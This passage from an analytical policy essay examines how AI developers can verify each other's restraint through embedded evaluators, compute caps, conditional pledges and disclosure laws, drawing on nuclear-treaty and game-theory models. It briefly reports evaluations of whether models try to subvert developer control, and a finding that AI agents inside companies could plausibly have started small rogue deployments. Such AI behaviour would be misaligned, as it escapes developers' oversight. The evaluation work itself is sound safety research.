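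The redaction hid Anthropic's methods, but competitors could still learn that large gains from automating research were possible. That knowledge may be valuable even without the methods. Flyorov, the Soviet physicist who noticed the missing American papers on fission, had much less information. The redaction also meant that readers had to rely on METR's judgement, because they could not examine its best evidence.

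Google DeepMind, by contrast, disclosed that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to an October report by Decrypt (2026), *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily. One new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

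A rival that found this reassuring may have had reason to reconsider a month later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported on 29 November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements may cover different periods or use different definitions of progress. Companies choose their own measures, so an outsider can't tell who is pulling ahead just by comparing Google DeepMind's index with METR's estimate.

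Rivals' responses to these two disclosures are unknown. Anthropic itself next announced its delay, 25 days after METR's report. A leader that learns its lead is growing might well give up some of that lead for safety, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the report also gave Anthropic a direct reason for concern, because faster progress leaves less time to make each model safe.

### How far this record can be trusted

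The 2026 record is too short to show whether visible restraint makes rivals slow down. Two companies account for most of it. Both had models that broke into other organizations' systems within the same few months, both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and both faced a government that had begun to review models before release. They might therefore have paused in the same summer even if neither was responding to the other.

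When OpenAI was considering a safety slowdown in September, it was also short of the computing power to serve its customers. If a company in that position postpones a large training run, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay is due to restraint and how much to the shortage. The public record also omits whatever developers kept private, and it would not include Anthropic's April freeze if the company had not chosen to describe it later.

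Even so, these events are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim that no laboratory can slow down alone. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and then launched a model that attracted more customers than it could serve. In August, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and denied that the laboratories were in a prisoner's dilemma. He argued that the danger had become so great that stopping alone was rational and would make it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced. A pause of a few weeks can't settle their disagreement, because a company can recover from it before rivals gain much, and neither company has tried a unilateral halt long enough to lose its place.

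A better test would be a developer that had no incident of its own, slowed down soon after a rival did, and resumed when the rival resumed. Anthropic's November delay comes closest, since it followed OpenAI's September delay and no incident prompted it. But Amodei attributed it to Anthropic's own standards, not to OpenAI's delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. That would also make it much easier to tell whether one company's restraint had influenced another's.

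### The charge that restraint is marketing

Critics have questioned the motives behind these announcements from the start. The Fudan analysis points out that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, shortly after a funding round valued it at $965 billion and three days before it called for a pause mechanism. Investors also learned from warnings about powerful models how powerful the models were. Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", though his company was publicly supporting a slowdown by late July. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think the June call was genuine and suspected that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

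Others think the aim is to protect companies that are already ahead. According to the Fudan analysis, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed similar objections to the July statement, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. It described these criticisms as having merit.

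Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The Fudan analysis describes one such case, although it presents the case as part of the company's branding. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its bans on the US Defense Department using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic said would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. This is evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for some of its principles. It is weaker evidence about whether the company would slow down, because the dispute was over how the military could use its models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't,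 and sometimes has its hand forced by circumstances.

Whether the proposed rules would protect incumbents depends partly on their details. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing only for models above a computing-power threshold. This would exempt most small companies but not a well-funded developer of large open models, the kind of competitor Sacks had in mind. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the suspicion of self-interest altogether and sees Amodei's writing as motivated by a sincere sense of duty to describe what is coming. But Amodei's motives don't determine who would benefit from the rules or whether the rules are good.

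Restraint that benefits the company practicing it might even spread more easily. Amodei relies on this in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is the most specific account of imitation that any developer has given, though it comes from the company that benefits from it. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name the practice only to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other employers a false idea of the practice's importance. He also objects that Anthropic, by trying to lead in capability to set an example, induces others to race for capability too.

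In Nolan's view, the two companies were competing in the summer of 2026 to show which was more attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. That competition rewards what is visible to recruits, customers and investors. They can easily see a six-week delay in a training schedule, but few of them can judge whether it delays dangerous capabilities by six weeks or by two days.

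## Ways of showing restraint without speeding up the race

Rivals learn little from a publicly announced delay about how fast a company is still moving. A developer that wants rivals to reciprocate has to decide what evidence to show, to whom, how soon, and in how much detail, and what happens if someone breaks a promise. By December 2026 developers had tried parts of such arrangements, mostly to check whether their models were safe, but none had used them to prove to a rival that it was keeping to a limit on its speed.

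### A limit instead of a score

A developer can publish what its best model can do, or it can accept a limit and let someone confirm that it stays below that limit. If it publishes scores, close rivals can see how little caution they would have to give up to win. With confirmation, they learn only that the developer is still showing restraint, which is the information that models of pacing require them to have.

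*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer limits. In its model, a regulator oversees one firm whose technology may be good or bad. Both learn which it is by waiting and by scaling the technology up, which is irreversible. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares too little about harm or too much about gains. The regulator can use taxes, bans or any mix of them. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may have scaled by each date, which changes as new evidence arrives.

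The firm is always free to go slower than the cap. Because it is more eager than the regulator, it does so only if it has learned something worrying or wants to wait for news, and the regulator welcomes the delay in either case. So the regulator doesn't need to find out what the firm knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, the cap is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon partway through.

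Their model has no rivals, which limits its use for understanding a race. If one cap applied to several developers, a follower could race up to it while the leader waited there, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. If a regulator lowered the cap after seeing one developer's confidential results, the others could guess why.

Computing power is probably the easiest thing to cap, because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also prohibit anyone from keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (a common AI chip) outside monitored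 sites. These limits are much closer to a halt than to pacing, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Accounting for computing power means counting the chips, recording how long they run, and checking that the declared jobs add up to the total. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them need 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. Small hidden clusters are therefore a minor problem, but large declared ones are harder to monitor. A data centre with 100,000 such chips could finish a forbidden run in seven hours, which is only 0.3 percent of its capacity over 90 days, so the accounts would have to be almost perfect to detect it. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a forbidden run would take 29 days, and even rough accounts would be enough to detect it.

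Accounting works better for a cap near the frontier than for one far below it. Accounting also misses progress that doesn't need a large training run. Better algorithms make models trained at the same threshold more capable each year, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, though research is much harder to monitor than chips. A cap on pretraining alone would also leave developers free to improve models through reinforcement learning.

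### Outsiders inside the company

The public can't do much with raw evidence from a laboratory, and a rival could use it to catch up. A trusted third party can examine the evidence and pass on only the conclusion, as Coe and Vaynman suggested for arms inspections. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could do this for AI.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests could not catch a secret training run either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's specific claims about safety. A claim such as "we have started no run above this size since January" would fit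 that format well.

The first pilots have other aims. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. That access would probably also let METR tell whether such a run was on hold, but nobody has asked it to report this to rivals.

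The terms of the pilots matter for any later use, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. A rival could learn something from that refusal but would have to guess the reason for it.

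Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised on 12 September. Several safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Rivals also have to believe that the evaluator is independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Goodfire would struggle to meet these conditions if they were read strictly, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

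More outsiders are due to check AI companies' safety. Six US companies signed a White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

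### Fast alarms and slow reports

An evaluator could report a breach immediately and withhold everything else for months. Rivals need to know about a breach before it brings a decisive advantage. Information about capability can wait, because its main effect on rivals is to show them how far ahead or behind they are.

Most current proposals use one schedule for both. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends continuous assessment, clear ways to escalate urgent findings, and detailed public reports at least every quarter. If a company broke a limit the day after a quarterly report, its rivals might not find out for three months. To prevent that delay, the escalation process would have to alert rivals to breaches as well as managers.

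*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked outside assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish. Companies can reasonably ask for this delay when the finding is a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but not when it is a forbidden training run, because the delay would only extend the cheater's lead.

METR has already shown that competing developers will accept a delayed joint report. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company received a private report. METR said the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, though not very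 robust ones. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

If a report contains a warning, the delay means the public gets that warning late. By the time the public read about the agents from February and March, the companies were using newer ones.

### Pledges that start on one date

If every company makes a promise that depends on what its competitors do, as Anthropic's does, each can wait for the others to start. Developers can avoid this by signing a conditional pledge with a common start date. The pledge binds nobody until every named developer has signed, and all of them begin on the same day, say 30 days after the last signature.

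A company that signs an agreement to stop together gives up almost nothing if others refuse, and nobody has to stop first. Faster detection can undermine such an agreement by tempting each side to wait for proof that the other has stopped. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each side learns only that a rival has stopped, not when. An evaluator that recorded when each company stopped could report any that continued past the agreed date, so waiting for proof would itself be a breach.

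Nuclear treaties show how such a pledge can succeed or fail. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature, once the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it and several never have. A pledge among AI developers should therefore name only those whose absence would make restraint pointless. A third party could also keep the signatures secret until the list was complete, so that no company revealed how eager it was to slow down.

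*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a different trigger, a model failing a test for dangerous capabilities. Its developer then pauses some of its work, and other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work too. They resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds. The pause targets a known danger, but every rival also learns that someone has reached the capability, and a company that doubted the danger might be encouraged to pursue it.

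A government could replace the pledge with an order. AI Futures Project lists a mandatory temporary pause, which would also cover internal models, as the simplest of four options for pacing US developers, and thinks the government could impose one with little preparation. An order would bind domestic companies that won't sign the pledge, but not foreign ones.

### How much detail rivals need

A bare yes or no reveals the least about a company, but readers have to trust whoever gives it more than they would with a fuller answer. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic's progress had this weakness. Such an answer can also rest on little evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most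 of the company's tests had become too easy for the model.

An evaluator can publish its methods in detail but report its results only in broad terms. Rivals could then judge whether the evaluator would have noticed a breach, without learning how capable the model was. Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work at OpenAI is a step in this direction.

Averages don't hide individual results well when there are few companies. If a monitor publishes the average progress of two companies, each can use its own figure to calculate the other's exactly. With four companies, each can calculate only the average of the other three, but any two that share their figures can calculate the average of the remaining two.

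Laws in California and the European Union already give officials information that the public doesn't see. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. From 2027, officials will publish an annual report that combines these incident reports without naming the companies.

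The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also report serious incidents and keep technical documentation for regulators. The public gets a summary of the training data and a list of the models the Commission considers systemic risks.

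The disclosures these laws make public tell a rival how a company says it will behave and something about the models it releases, but not when a training run began, how much computing power goes to internal research, or whether the company has delayed anything. Regulators in Brussels may learn that a very large run is under way, but a company that notifies them can legally continue at full speed.

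### When publicity spreads violations

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that publicity, which people usually expect to deter violations, can also spread them. Others who learn of a violation may conclude that the rule is weaker than they thought and that breaking it would do little harm to their reputations. They may also see the violation as a threat and break the rule to defend themselves.

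In their model, one state may break a rule, a second state can't see whether it has, and a well-informed enforcer decides whether to reveal a violation. The enforcer reveals it if it can force the violator to comply, or if the second state would comply anyway. It keeps the violation secret if it can't reverse it and revealing it would lead the second state to break the rule too.

Carnegie and Carson tested this on 13 nuclear programmes, using declassified American documents. The United States hid what it knew about the programmes of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In each case officials doubted they could stop the programme and feared other countries would copy it. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a weapon, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".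 The United States shared what it knew about the other eight programmes, sometimes only with other governments. It thought it could stop six of these, including South Korea's in 1975, and saw little risk that other countries would copy the remaining two, in Argentina and Brazil.

The United States had other reasons to protect Israel and Pakistan, which were its partners. But it exposed the programmes of South Korea and Taiwan, which were also partners, so partnership alone doesn't explain the pattern. Concealment also has a drawback, according to the paper, because once states know that an enforcer sometimes hides violations, they trust its silence less.

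This drawback would be severe between AI developers. Suppose an evaluator finds that A has trained a model above the agreed limit, and nobody can undo what A learned from it. If the evaluator stayed silent, B might not start racing, but it would keep holding back while A did not, and every later all-clear would be weaker evidence that A was complying. Rather than leave the choice to the evaluator, it seems better to have a rule, which could require the evaluator to give A a few days to stop and then tell B about both the breach and the repair.

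The agreed response should also be limited. If B may advance only as far as A did before both return to the limit, a single breach doesn't have to end the agreement. But A could then use a breach to renegotiate the speed, so a repeated breach would need a heavier response, such as ending the pledge.

Companies currently face few consequences for breaking a commitment. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as part of a self-regulatory approach. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own published framework. A company that wrote a pause into its framework could therefore be fined for ignoring it. But the fine is tiny for companies of this size, and a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The EU can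 fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its rules on documentation and risk, but not for racing.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

A follower may need more than evidence of the leader's restraint before it holds back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which a follower gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too wide nor too narrow.

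A simplified example shows why. Suppose a follower, F, could get technology worth 8 by doing its own research at a cost of 6, and would also have some chance of winning a prize worth 100. If F accepts the bargain, it gets the same technology free from the leader, saving 6, but gives up its chance at the prize. It accepts if that chance is at most 6 percent. Suppose the leader would lose 3 in sales by sharing. If F races instead, the leader expects to lose 1 from accidents, plus 100 times F's chance of winning. The leader therefore shares only if that chance is at least 2 percent. The bargain fails if F is so far behind that its chance is below 2 percent, or close enough that its chance is above 6 percent.

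In one worked case in Stafford and Trager's preliminary draft, both sides cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. The follower breaks the deal when the gap is one, and the leader breaks it when the gap is three or more. Surprisingly, the bargain can also fail when the stakes are low. If the prize in the draft's simplified example were worth only 3, the leader wouldn't share unless the follower had a 67 percent chance of winning, and no follower's chance is that high.

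Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats. If the leader paid the follower instead, the gap would grow until the follower was no longer a threat and the leader stopped paying. A follower that foresees this may refuse the payment deal from the start.

Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive even if one side can't see what the other is doing. For example, a follower that can't observe the leader's discoveries can insist on one transfer at fixed intervals. Secret research by the follower is a bigger problem, though cheating may not be worthwhile if the final breakthrough is distant or accidents would do serious harm.

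The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons, but some studies have found that countries receiving nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons. AI has the same difficulty, because a method for making a model more reliable may also make it more capable.

### What exists in December 2026

| Arrangement | Status | What it shows rivals about restraint |
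|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Pilots at OpenAI, and early work at Anthropic | Little so far, since they study safety |
| Evaluators who report only whether a company crossed a limit | Proposal | Whether restraint continues |
| Delayed joint reports | METR has published one | Past risks at four companies |
| External safety auditors | Due by 31 December | Unclear |
| Disclosure laws | In force | Policies and released models |
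| Accounting for computing power | Proposal, with some parts in development | Whether anyone has run a large training job |
| Pledges with a common start date | Proposal | Who has agreed to stop, and when |
| Adaptive speed limits and technology bargains | Theory | Whether a developer keeps to a cap or a deal |

Nobody has yet built the equipment that rivals who distrust each other would need to verify one another's large-scale computing use. In an August report, IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government and industry form a consortium to develop it, set up test sites for the hardware, and build one fully verifiable data centre. Until such tools exist, Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips.

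### Two close rivals and a distant follower

Suppose A and B are close rivals and F is well behind both. A and B suspect that one of them has a small lead but don't know which. They could agree to a cap on training runs that takes effect for both on the same day. One evaluator would work inside both companies, report any breach immediately, and otherwise say only that both were below the cap. Neither company would see the other's test scores.

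This arrangement would offer F too little, because F has less to lose from a race. A and B could jointly send F older, well-tested models and safety methods every six months, and in return F could let monitors account for its chips. The fixed schedule would keep F from learning how fast the leaders were progressing, and dealing with F jointly would keep it from playing one leader against the other. F can also accept closer inspection than the leaders can, because the leaders have less to gain from its secrets.

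Now suppose a website publishes a reliable ranking of all three companies' internal models, with scores. The effect on A and B follows from the model of Roussel and colleagues. Take a lead of 0.1, a 15 percent risk from racing, and a disaster twice as bad as winning safely is good, and leave the other numbers as they were. The payoffs are:

| | Both pause | Race while the other pauses | Both race |
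|---|---|---|---|
| **Either company, if neither knows who leads** | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| **A, once the ranking shows that it leads** | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| **B, once the ranking shows that it is behind** | 0.27 | 0.34 | −0.07 |

Before the ranking, each company does better by pausing if the other pauses too. Afterwards, B prefers to race because it now knows that it would probably lose if it paused. Once B races, A prefers to race too. The risk of disaster rises from zero to 15 percent, and both companies end up worse off than if they had kept pausing.

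The evaluator could still preserve the pause, because B gains from racing only if A doesn't respond in time. In this example, an 18 percent chance of an immediate response is enough to deter B. But if the lead were 0.2, even perfect detection wouldn't deter B. A would do better by continuing to pause while B raced (0.51) than by racing too (0.45), so A wouldn't respond.

The ranking could end the bargain with F by either lowering or raising the estimate of F's chance of winning. Suppose everyone had put that chance at 4 percent, within the range where both sides accept the bargain. If the scores show that it is 1 percent, the leaders stop sharing. If they show 8 percent, F starts racing, and A and B may have to end their pause to stay ahead.

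### Leaks, inferences and developers outside the deal

Intermediaries can leak information. METR has examined incidents at Anthropic and will now study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it is well placed to compare the two companies, but any leak from it would be unusually valuable. OpenAI's arrangements include a secure environment on its own premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods. These reduce the risk, but evaluators still remember what they have seen. It would help to assign a separate team to each company and have a small group see only the teams' yes-or-no answers. A company could also buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

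A limit also reveals something about a company's capability. If a company must say whether it has crossed each of ten thresholds, its rivals can easily reconstruct a ranking. One or two thresholds, the same for everyone and reported on fixed dates, reveal much less. Anyone can already test and rank the models on sale, but secrecy about internal models is still useful as long as the public ranking is an unreliable guide to them. In the example above, with a lead of 0.1, B keeps pausing even without any threat from A if the public ranking matches the internal one at most about 75 percent of the time. This protection would disappear if companies released every model as soon as they built it.

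Developers outside the agreement are a harder problem, because a better evaluator or a coarser report can't stop them from catching up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Participants could agree to raise their cap as outsiders approach, so that they could stop holding back before they lost their lead. But this would give outsiders some control over the speed of the race.

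Governments can, to some extent, watch developers outside the agreement without their consent. IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor computing power abroad, which would avoid the conflict over inspections that Coe and Vaynman describe. But such monitoring would be better at finding large data centres than at showing what happens inside them. If a follower is close enough to be a threat but far enough behind to accept a deal, offering it a share of the technology may work better than surveillance. A developer that is neither in the agreement nor open to a bargain still limits how long the others can safely hold back.
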